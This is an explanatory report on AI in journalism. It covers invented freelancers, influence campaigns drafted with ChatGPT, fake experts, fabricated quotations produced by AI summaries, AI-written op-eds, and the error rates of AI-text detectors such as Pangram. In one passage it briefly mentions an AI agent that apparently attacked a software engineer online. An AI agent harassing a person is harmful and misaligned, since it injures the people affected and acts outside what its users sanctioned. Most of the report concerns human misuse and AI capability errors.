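Vague retractions let a writer keep using such a record. The lifestyle site PS, formerly Pop Sugar, had removed two of Goldiee's articles because they borrowed too heavily from other publications. Its notices mentioned only editorial standards, and Goldiee's portfolio still linked to them. The former PS editor told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor to ask her about Goldiee in a couple of months. If the notices had given the reason, all three could have learned it without asking her.

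### Opinion pages and political campaigns

Robson was exposed when he pitched an investigation to Türkiye Today. Its managing editor, Ilker Sezer, found that the evidence did not hold up and that Robson would not speak on video. Sezer also noticed that Robson's published articles repeatedly defended the Moroccan state and attacked its critics. That suggests a political purpose, though nobody has identified who was behind them. The Ottawa Citizen had published Robson three times in its opinion section without paying him. When its editors asked to meet him, he cited emergency dental surgery and a family visit to France, then said he was offended and stopped replying.

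Opinion sections are easy to get into because a column may contain no interviews and few new facts. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an AI-written column about the gig economy in April 2026. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, noticed nothing odd about the text, but became suspicious when the author sent an invoice under a different name. He then found the links in the author's email signature were dead. An editor elsewhere had already exposed the same person. Edwards found more AI-written columns among recent submissions and withdrew three he had planned to run.

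An operation from Iran used opinion articles on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, calls it "Bogus Bylines". Starting in July 2025, its operators placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names in about a dozen outlets. They instructed ChatGPT in Persian to revise long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. ChatGPT also wrote the covering letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The operators gave the invented writers social media accounts and presented most of them as living in the United States. Meta had found one of the names, "Michael Harrison", when it stopped an Iranian campaign in March, but the operation continued until October.

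The figure of almost 100 articles overstates how many editors the operators fooled. Posts by "Ervin B. Hoskins" appeared on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, which said they were on a community platform where staff do not review articles before publication. The Port St Joe Star, a small Florida newspaper, did choose to publish a Hoskins column, which warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, had received the column from PeaceVoice, a small think tank that regularly sent him material, and did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice. The Star removed the column, but in October the same text was still online at another Florida title.

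OpenAI thought the activity resembled an influence campaign for hire, but could not identify the company or person responsible. It could see the drafting because the operators used its service. Anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer avoids that scrutiny, so editors would have to find the deception themselves.

Fake columnists were getting published before ChatGPT. In 2020 a network of at least 19 fake personas placed columns on right-wing news sites. PressProgress, a Canadian news site, described one of them, a supposed Middle East analyst called "Joseph Labba". Some outlets have published more than one fake columnist. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard carried a report by Code for Africa, which investigates disinformation, on a columnist called "Godsin" whose work had appeared on 27 websites, including Vanguard's own. Vanguard had also published another fictitious author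 from an earlier investigation. Language models mainly help the people behind such personas write fluent columns in a foreign language and produce many more of them.

Some invented writers appear to be selling something. Dupré (2026), in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*, reported on four supposed freelancers whose articles in Forbes, HuffPost and elsewhere promoted particular cryptocurrencies. A writer who profits from the promotion can offer articles for free, so the editor never receives an invoice that might reveal the false identity.

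### Experts on request

Many reporters find experts through services such as Qwoted and ResponseSource, where they post a question and experts or public relations firms reply. This saves hours of phone calls, but a reporter who has never met the expert depends on whatever checks the service has made.

In April 2025 Press Gazette reported that British and American media had widely quoted experts who were fake or had doubtful credentials. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories. Many of the comments came back so quickly that AI had probably written them. The companies behind the experts sold vapes, sex toys, CBD oil and essay-writing services, among other things, and apparently wanted links from respected news sites so they would rank higher in search results. Clickout bought whole publications for the same advantage, but a company can also get a link by emailing comments from a fake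 expert.

Reporters introduced extra checks after that investigation, but "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" still appeared in the media more than 30 times in 2026. She was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the resident expert at Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Tom's Guide quoted her on the benefits of sunlight, and Vice on the wall colour that might calm an anxious dog. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) reports no sign of her practice online. Her portrait and much of her output appeared to be AI-generated, and her social media profiles all led back to Davincified. Qwoted removed her profile after her details proved false.

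Advice on wall colours will seldom hurt anyone, but she had also told a psychology website how she helped someone "finally feel their grief". Readers would assume that she had treated a patient. The journalists could have asked for her professional registration or phoned her practice before quoting her.

### Checks, and what they cost honest writers

Problems with payment exposed the false writers at Wired and the Mississippi Free Press, but only after publication. An outlet that collected payment details when it commissioned an article would run into the same problems before publishing it. This costs little and is probably worth doing everywhere, although it doesn't help with unpaid columns, and some honest writers live in countries where ordinary bank transfers are difficult.

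Calling the people quoted does more for readers, because it tests the article's claims as well as the writer's identity. The Local now asks all its freelancers for annotated drafts, which show an editor where each fact came from. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor at the technology publication Digital Frontier, began asking writers for their interviewees' identification. That might frighten off a worker who wants to describe an abusive employer, and a phone call from the editor would often work as well. The main obstacle is a lack of staff. The Grind's editors observed that fact-checking was traditionally done by interns and junior reporters, and that publishers cut those jobs early. A phone call also cannot establish much about a personal essay or an opinion column.

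Many editors now ask to see the writer on video. The request alone can be revealing, since Robson refused and Goldiee switched to audio. But *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) describes a sender who did appear. Three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, had received nearly identical pitches under different names within three minutes. Krichel, one of its editors, arranged a video call. A young man appeared, said he lived in Nigeria and had no plans to interview anyone for the story, and denied using AI. The call showed that he was a real person, but his answer about interviews was a much better reason to turn him down.

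Editors can learn more from a call by asking specific questions. The Markup (2026) interviewed a job candidate who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina, but could say nothing about the place except that it felt freezing, on a day when the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. The interviewer later sent a screenshot to a contact at a publication that had employed the man the candidate claimed to be, and the contact confirmed that it showed someone else.

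A meeting in person is harder to fake. The Ottawa Citizen now considers opinion pitches from new writers only if they live in Ottawa or spend time there often, and they must meet a staff journalist and pose for a photograph. This suits a city newspaper that wants local writers, and the Mississippi Free Press has also turned to local networks to recruit freelancers. At a publication that covers the world, such a rule would exclude most of the people best placed to write for it. Hune-Brown is wary when a writer in another country pitches a local story, which is sensible for a Toronto magazine but could easily become a prejudice against foreign freelancers.

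Writers who need anonymity, such as dissidents or people describing a crime against them, can still use a pen name if one editor knows who they are. The writer has to trust the outlet to keep the secret, and a copy of a passport in a small newsroom's email is a risk. Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's National Observer, has suggested a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers could prove their identity once and then pitch to many editors. That would reduce the number of copies of identity documents, but it would also give the association a say in who counts as a journalist, and people with no published work might struggle to qualify.

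Newcomers have already lost the most. Thomson commissioned a promising pitch on holiday rentals in rural Indigenous territories and nearly published the article before he noticed that the draft had no characters or named sources. By May 2026, neither he nor Hune-Brown had put out another open call, and both were relying on writers they knew. Their reaction is understandable, since small newsrooms do not have time to check every unfamiliar writer, but it shuts out people without connections, whom The Local in particular was set up to reach. When Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked freelancers and editors about AI, the 45 respondents were divided on whether it had reduced the amount of work, but Adami warned that suspicious editors could make it harder for young journalists to start.

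Hune-Brown has gone back to meeting young writers for coffee before they pitch. He also advises them to introduce themselves to editors early, though he acknowledges that Goldiee did this months before her first pitch.

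## What happens when a real writer uses AI and does not say so?

Marco Buscaglia would have passed any check on his identity. He had edited a weekly newspaper in the Chicago suburbs about 30 years earlier, and in 2025 he was writing freelance features late at night after a day job editing and proofreading for AT&T. He wrote parts of "Heat Index", a summer guide of more than 50 pages that the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed that May. Ten of the 15 books on its reading list did not exist.

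Buscaglia had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and had not checked them. One was a novel called *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee, who said on X that she had not written it and would not. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) showed that the guide also contained false experts. Buscaglia's advice on hanging hammocks quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. A real Mark Ellison works in the area, but he runs his own forest-therapy company and had never communicated with Buscaglia. Ellison had once written about hammocks for the state tourism board and guessed that this was why his name had come up. Another article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University, but Cornell has no such employee.

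### A supplement that nobody checked

Several people handled the guide before publication, and at each stage people assumed that someone else had checked it. Buscaglia said that he usually looked up his sources and thought he had done so for the hammock quotation. He sent his first draft to King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers, and said the company made no substantive changes. King Features prohibits its writers from creating material with AI, but enforcing that rule depends on writers admitting that they have broken it, and Buscaglia had not mentioned ChatGPT. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing him.

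Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, did not review the guide either. Its spokesperson Victor Lim told 404 Media that it had never reviewed King Features' inserts. They came from a newspaper publisher, he said in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, so "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". Melissa Bell, the chief executive, admitted that she had approved the supplements without looking into them closely when she took over in 2024. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes a letter in which she described her reasoning as "Let's not sacrifice any revenue". The Inquirer had bought comics and puzzles from King Features for more than 40 years, and its publisher said that the newsroom had played no part in the guide.

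Readers were the least able to know any of this. Both newspapers put their own logos on the cover, and the Sun-Times did not mention that another company had produced the guide. The reading list had no byline, so the newspaper's name was the only assurance that anyone had checked it.

Buscaglia took the blame. In an email to NPR, quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he said that the newspapers trusted what they bought and "It's on me 100 percent." But others shared the responsibility, since anyone at the three organisations could have found the false titles with a few minutes of searching. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes a more accurate account by Melissa Bell, who wrote that AI had played a part but that people had submitted the stories, sent them to partners and printed them. Low pay also contributed.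 Buscaglia said he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, which is too little to cover much checking.

The Sun-Times now holds licensed material to its own editorial standards and tells readers where that material came from. Either rule would have helped in May 2025, although under the second alone readers would only have known who was responsible.

### How a summary becomes a quotation

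Buscaglia had asked a chatbot for ideas, but other writers have started from a real person's statements and still published words the person never used. The clearest account comes from Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica. In February 2026 he was working on a story about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked online. Shambaugh had written about the episode on his blog, and Edwards wanted to quote him.

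Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, and Tobitt both report Edwards's explanation. He was in bed with a fever and had hardly slept. He tried to use an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog post and list them for his outline. The tool did not process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes and put it in the article as a quotation without checking it against the post. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said it, and Ars Technica retracted the story.

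The same thing can happen with any speech, report or transcript. A reporter gives the text to a chatbot and asks for the main points. The model doesn't have to keep the speaker's wording, so it may merge two sentences or add a livelier phrase, and it may put quotation marks around the result. The reporter copies the answer into a file of notes, where it looks just like the passages copied from the original. Later the reporter needs a quotation for the article and picks a line with the speaker's name beside it. The line sounds plausible, as Goldiee's quotations did, so the editor does not query it. At any point, someone could have found the mistake within seconds by searching the original for the exact words.

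Reporters have always risked confusing paraphrase with quotation in their own notebooks. But a reporter who wrote the paraphrase has at least read or heard the original and may remember paraphrasing it, whereas someone who has read only a chatbot's summary has no such memory.

A New York Times article in April 2026 contained an error of this kind that changed the speaker's position. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as calling members of Parliament who switch parties "turncoats" who should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". On May 1, more than two weeks after publication, the newspaper explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech quoted in the corrected article, Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to throw such members out, which would leave the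 decision to voters in each district rather than force an immediate election for every defector. The original sentence would therefore have misled readers about what he wanted even as a paraphrase.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who had also run the Irish business of the publisher Mediahuis, wrote a blog about journalism. Menno van den Bos, reporting for NRC, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the blog's 53 posts. Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini and worked from the summaries. He said that in doing so he had wrongly put words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases".

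Emily Bell, one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, did not accept this. In *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), her article for the Columbia Journalism Review, she points out that nobody can paraphrase words that do not exist. One post had attributed remarks to eight commentators in a special issue of the Review, but Bell says none of them appeared in it. She looked for an occasion when she might have talked about "immersive knowledge" and found none. Vandermeersch had also realised late in 2025 that two of his articles contained invented quotations, and had left them uncorrected. That is harder to excuse than the original mistake, because by then he knew his method could produce false quotations.

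A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske asked an AI tool to summarise experts' comments from an earlier Berlingske article, but the request did not include the article, and the tool made up the results. In May 2026 the newspaper removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations. Its rules allowed AI summaries where appropriate, provided that a journalist processed the output.

Politiken, another Danish newspaper, had made a similar mistake a year earlier. It has a tool that creates fact boxes from its own archive, but someone used a general AI tool instead to make one about an author, and it gave false information about his prizes and books. Both newsrooms had a sensible procedure that relied on a trusted source text. When the text was missing, the tool still produced something that looked finished, so nobody noticed.

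Expertise did not prevent these errors. Edwards reported on AI for a living, and Vandermeersch was a fellow in journalism and society at Mediahuis. Software that detects AI-written text would probably not have caught the false quotations in the Ars Technica story either. Edwards said he and his co-author had written the article themselves, which would make those quotations the only machine-written part.

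Ars Technica has since told its reporters not to use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. The rule prevents the mistake at the first step, and a tired reporter can remember it. It also seems to rule out some harmless uses, such as asking a model to find the passages in a 400-page report where an official discusses costs. A newsroom could allow that and still require reporters to copy every quotation from the original themselves. I would be surprised if many newsrooms went as far, because searching long documents is one of the more useful things these tools do.

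### Sentences from another critic

In January 2026 The New York Times published Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. Preston said that he had written a draft and then used an AI tool on it, and that the tool "dropped in" language from Christobel Kent's Guardian review of the novel. He did not notice, and checking quotations would not have caught the problem. A reader spotted it, and in March the newspaper added a note that called his reliance on AI and his use of another writer's work clear violations of its standards.

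Preston's account is believable. A writer who asks for help with a finished draft does not expect new material and may not look for it. But for Kent, the result was about the same as if he had copied her on purpose. Readers of both reviews thought they had two independent opinions of the novel, when part of one came from the other. A fact-checker might not have found anything wrong, since the borrowed passages could be accurate. To find the copying, someone would have had to compare the review with others already in print.

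Reporters at other titles have also used AI on their drafts, and readers sometimes find out only because nobody deleted the chatbot's remarks. In July 2026 an article in Marie Claire Australia about a film of *The Odyssey* included a chatbot's comment that one version "feels a little tighter and more magazine-style". The publisher, Are Media, said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, as its policy allows. In May of that year, The Telegraph removed a paragraph, apparently written by a chatbot, from a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The paragraph introduced two extra subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". The Telegraph declined to comment.

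### Opinions that the author stands behind

The problem is harder to identify when a columnist uses AI and agrees with every sentence. The column may contain no false quotations or stolen phrases, and the columnist is available to answer questions. Newspapers have responded to such columns in very different ways.

In March 2026, the Australian news site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of the latest article, which was about using ethical influence. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to check the sense and spelling, suggest subheadings and in some cases improve the phrasing. Most of that is ordinary proofreading, but Crikey's guidelines prohibited AI. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky the guidelines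 beforehand. The Saturday Paper, whose publisher also bans AI, kept one of her articles and added a note about her limited use of ChatGPT "for research and as a thesaurus".

In June The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by Cath Ellis, a professor at Western Sydney University who studies academic integrity. Ellis denied that the piece was written "by" AI. "It was written with AI," she said, "and there's a really big difference there." The university said she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own work to Microsoft's Copilot, whose summary became the basis of the early drafts. It called this "sophisticated and appropriate". The Herald's executive editor, Luke McIlveen, replied that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication".

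The Financial Times chose a milder remedy in August. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, had used AI to condense a long draft of a column about Trump's tariffs before he submitted it. The detector Pangram rated the published text as 79% AI, which suggests that the condensing replaced much of his wording. The newspaper kept the column online. In a note at the top, it explained what had happened and said that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. Its editors had worked on the column without knowing that AI had already rewritten it. If an editor had shortened the draft instead, no note would have been needed, because someone at the newspaper would have known what had been cut.

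There is a good case for a strict ban. It spares editors from arguing over how much AI use is acceptable, which they have little means of settling. Ellis's method seems more defensible than asking a chatbot for 800 words on cheating, but the editor sees only the finished article and has to take the author's word for how it was written. A ban also protects the work of choosing words. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the media critic Kennedy (2026) says that writing is how he thinks through ideas. Someone who starts from a machine's draft may come to agree with an argument they would never have reached alone, and neither they nor their readers would be able to tell.

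The drawback of a ban is that it can treat a spelling check the same way as a column written from a one-line request. Removing Tarnawsky's articles seems excessive if her account is right, especially since Crikey had not told her the rule. A note like the one in the Financial Times lets readers judge the argument knowing that AI was used. Removal is better suited to articles whose facts nobody can vouch for.

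### The Wall Street Journal's defence

On August 24, 2026, less than two weeks after the Hausmann affair, The Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. The column criticised Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, for intervening in the bond market to hold down government borrowing costs. It drew attention partly because Druckenmiller had once worked with Bessent and is something of a mentor to him. People on social media soon noticed its style. One sentence about higher bond yields ended "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice", and Pangram rated the whole text as AI-written.

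Stanley Druckenmiller was unembarrassed about using AI for his WSJ op-ed criticizing Bessent. "Of course I used AI," he said in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, and compared it to using a calculator for mathematics. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He also did not see why anyone cared. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message."

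Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended him. Gigot said the question was whether a column reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He then openly set out a double standard in his own column, which *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes at length. Under it, the section's own writers may not let AI draft anything, because readers need to know that they are not "subcontracting" their ideas or prose. Outside contributors may use AI to draft, because they are not professional writers and readers come to them for their expertise.

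The Journal did not add a disclosure to the column even after Druckenmiller's admission, according to a Washington Post report republished by Jewish World Review. A spokesperson said the newsroom follows different standards from the opinion pages. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that some newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent. Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept AI-written opinion articles, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

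Gigot's position is stronger than much of the reaction allowed. Many people who know a lot about bonds, or about nursing, write badly or are writing in their second language. A newspaper that judges them on their prose will publish fluent people with less to say. The financial readers Druckenmiller was addressing seem to have agreed. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that his column drew more attention among them for its substance than for its style. The column also meets the main conditions of source accountability. A reporter telephoned Druckenmiller, he answered for the argument, and his reputation will suffer if he is wrong about the bond market. The Journal's rule keeps a person answerable for a position in this way, while a ban protects the reader's belief that the person also wrote the sentences.

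### Is a chatbot just a cheaper ghostwriter?

Gigot asked how different AI was from the speechwriters and Washington writing shops that politicians and chief executives already employ. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) also noted that junior staff and public relations firms have long written newspaper columns for well-known people. The signatory usually talks to the ghostwriter and approves the result, and the newspaper does not tell readers that someone else wrote it. Gigot suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with his earlier columns. If that was acceptable, it is hard to explain why replacing the staff with software made his opinion less genuine. AI also offers similar help to people who could never afford a speechwriter.

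A human ghostwriter, however, is a second person who can question a weak claim and later explain it, like the desk colleague who writes up a reporter's notes. A writer who works alone with a chatbot may have no such check. It also matters whose words they are. Kennedy recalls that nobody minded Joe Biden's paid speechwriters during his 1988 presidential campaign, but Biden had to withdraw after using the words of the British politician Neil Kinnock. Unlike the speechwriters, Kinnock had not agreed to lend Biden his words. Preston's book review shows that someone using AI can take another person's words without knowing it.

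The comparison may also be a stronger argument against ghostwriting than for AI. Kennedy would make newspapers disclose both. He accepts that disclosure would weaken a chief executive's argument, and thinks it should if the executive could not be bothered to write it. Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, is less concerned about telling readers, who he thinks roughly understand how such columns are produced. But Tofel would require editors to know "who or what has done the writing" and to make sure that the signatory stands behind every word. This test is stricter than Gigot's, which concerns the argument as a whole, and it seems better because a column's errors are usually in particular sentences.

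Gigot doubted that disclosure would work in practice. As the Greek news outlet To Vima summarises his objection, newspapers would have to interrogate every contributor about how they had used a chatbot. Contributors could lie, but they can also lie about their financial interests, and editors still have good reason to ask. An editor who asks whether AI drafted the text and then has the author explain two or three of its claims by phone would learn most of what Tofel wants to know.

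The Journal's approach is also hard to apply to people its editors do not know. Gigot could say that nobody doubted Druckenmiller's opinion because the newspaper had dealt with him for years. An unknown economist with an identical draft would have no such history, and an editor would have reason to wonder whether the economist existed. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, complained that the same behaviour can end anyone else's career. Gigot's own rules partly support this, since he thinks younger writers who do not learn to write for themselves should leave the business.

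Strict newspapers can enforce a ban only when they find out that a writer has used AI. Hausmann and Druckenmiller were both prominent enough for strangers to run their columns through a detector. After the Druckenmiller dispute, Semafor ran a month of guest articles from the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post through a detector called Pangram. It labelled ten of the 310 articles as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*.

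## How much published news is written with AI, and can detectors tell?

Semafor's count of guest columns and most of the accusations against individual writers depended on the detector Pangram. Pangram examines only the wording of a text, not the writer's notes or drafts, so its results are of little use to anyone who doesn't know its error rate.

### How a detector works

Pangram is a language model that Pangram Labs trains on many kinds of human and AI text. According to *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), training on easy examples gets a detector to about 99% accuracy. To improve on that, the company searches huge collections of web text for human writing that resembles a chatbot's, has AI produce similar passages, and trains the detector on both. During training, it also penalizes the detector much more for flagging a human text than for missing an AI text.

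A detector can learn the wrong clue from such data. An early version of Pangram did very well on a large set of Wikipedia articles because the human-written ones contained oddly formatted name pronunciations. It did badly on articles the company had collected by hand, which lacked that flaw.

Pangram divides an article into segments, scores each one and combines the results into an overall score and a label. To classify an article by its score, someone has to set a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score at or above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that score below it. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this with 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of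 four AI models. When they raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, but its false negative rate for Claude Opus 4's passages rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. A free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model, wrongly flagged about nine in ten human passages even at the higher threshold.

People often take a detector's percentage for the share of the words that AI wrote, or for the chance that AI was involved. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that these percentages are program outputs, and that nobody has independently established the proportions they seem to describe. Pangram 4 also gives a confidence rating of high, medium or low. Its documentation, quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, warns that this rating "is not a calibrated probability estimate", so an editor cannot assume that "high" means right 95%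 of the time. Detectors look for habits of style, which some people share with AI, rather than for a watermark, which is a pattern that the model itself puts into the text.

Most readers are poor at spotting AI text, but some are very good. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge 300 non-fiction articles and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with language models was wrong about only one article. The group did better than most of the detectors tested, even on text that the researchers had paraphrased to disguise its origin. These readers relied heavily on certain words but also noticed subtler features, and they could give reasons that a writer might dispute. A group like this could help an editor assess a doubtful submission, but it could hardly check all of a country's newspapers.

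### Nine per cent of newspaper articles

Russell and colleagues used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They collected the articles by downloading up to 50 recent ones from each paper's news feed about twice a week. Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1% of the total. It labelled 5.2% of all the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed.

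The mixed label does not distinguish between a reporter who asked a chatbot to tidy two paragraphs and one who asked it to write them from scratch. The researchers also counted Pangram's "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" verdicts as mixed, so some of these articles are uncertain cases.

Two of the eight authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram Labs, which Spero cofounded, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*. The company benefits if people believe that AI writing is common and that its product can detect it, which is a good reason to look at tests by outsiders such as Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial interest.

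Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. When the researchers calculated a separate rate for each newspaper, the smaller papers averaged 8.5%, but half of them were below 3%. A minority of papers that use AI heavily pulls up the average. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover only about half the newspapers.

Rates varied widely by owner. They were above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst and Nash Holdings, the owner of The Washington Post. At Boone, Pangram flagged more than two-thirds of science and technology articles.

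Weather had the highest rate of any topic at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. Crime and war were each close to 5%. The weather figure may be less reliable because publishers have long produced weather reports from templates, and Emi advises customers not to run Pangram on template-based writing. The researchers tested for false alarms on articles from before ChatGPT, but those were opinion pieces, which are almost never about the weather.

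The rate was 8.0% for articles in English and 31.0% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation of human reporting probably doesn't fully explain the higher rate. The researchers had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the results through Pangram. Translation generally lowered the AI score, and it made AI text look human much more often than it made human text look AI-written. The count can therefore miss articles in which AI chose every word of the translation, because Pangram would label many of them as human. The documentation for the later Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside its scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*.

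The audit also covers 44,803 opinion articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 428 of them, just under 1%, according to its *Is AI Writing the News?*. The share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, the share was 4.6% for opinion pieces and 0.7% for the same papers' news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, and veteran columnists were below 0.5%. In Semafor's 2026 count, Pangram flagged 50 of 310 guest articles in the same three newspapers. This suggests a further rise, but the two counts are not directly comparable because Semafor left out staff columnists, who use AI least.

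### Disclosure and errors

The team checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. The sample includes one article per newspaper, so a newspaper that labels hundreds of automated weather reports counts no more than one with a single unlabelled article. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated conditions, and two prohibited it but had each published an article that Pangram flagged. In an earlier, smaller check, according to Pangram, the only disclosures were on environmental reports such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts.

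To compare accuracy, Russell and colleagues checked another 200 articles by hand, 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human, leaving out those labelled mixed. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human. An article in The Advocate-Messenger about the paper's own history said it was printed five days a week, but it is printed twice a week. A Suncoast News report of a commissioners' meeting included quotations that did not match the transcript, the same kind of error as in the Ars Technica story.

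A difference of 41 to five is too large to be due to chance, though with groups of 100 the ratio is only approximate. Part of the gap may come from the newspapers rather than the AI, since the papers that rely most on AI may have the fewest people to check facts. If these rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 of the fully AI-generated articles and about 8,500 of the articles labelled human would contain a false claim. The second number is larger because there are many more articles labelled human. People therefore probably still wrote most of the articles with false claims in 2025, even though the AI-generated articles were much more likely to contain one.

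### More recent and foreign figures

The 9% figure covers one summer in the United States and may well be out of date. In June 2026, the team announced on the project's website (AI News Audit, 2025) that it had added articles up to June 12 and re-scored everything with Pangram 3.3, but the announcement doesn't include a new overall rate. On the wider web, the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, a share that has been growing since late 2022 (Chavda, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*).

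The evidence on Britain describes publishers' practices but does not count AI-written articles. Press Gazette reports that most national titles do not use AI to write stories. However, Reach uses it to rewrite stories for its other titles and to turn weather bulletins into news, and the local newspaper group Newsquest uses it to write stories from press releases. Undisclosed AI text also comes from public relations agencies, which have placed fake AI-written press releases in mainstream British publications more than 1,000 times.

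### How many of the flags are wrong?

Tests by outsiders mostly support Pangram Labs' claim that false alarms are rare. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before ChatGPT. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by recent models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models can now also detect AI text with few false alarms. In the same tests, Pangram 4.1 had none and caught 96.7% of the AI texts.

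Detectors miss more AI-written text when someone writes the prompt carefully. The research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style, and they missed between 10% and 18% of them. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that how much Pangram misses in research abstracts also depends on which model was used. For these reasons, the audit has probably missed some AI-written news.

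However, a light edit by AI can trigger a flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test in which AI lightly edited human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of their edited versions and 80% of the edited versions of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. So the 9% is best read as the share of articles with noticeable AI wording. The 5.2% that Pangram labelled AI-generated is closer to the share of articles that AI wrote a substantial part of, though some of those may also be human drafts that AI reworded.

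Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 of their articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but to only 392 of the 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. The researchers think the disagreement is mostly due to how the two programs treat mixed text. That is plausible, given how rarely Pangram flags old human writing, but nobody knows how the reporters wrote the 108 articles that only Pangram labelled AI-generated.

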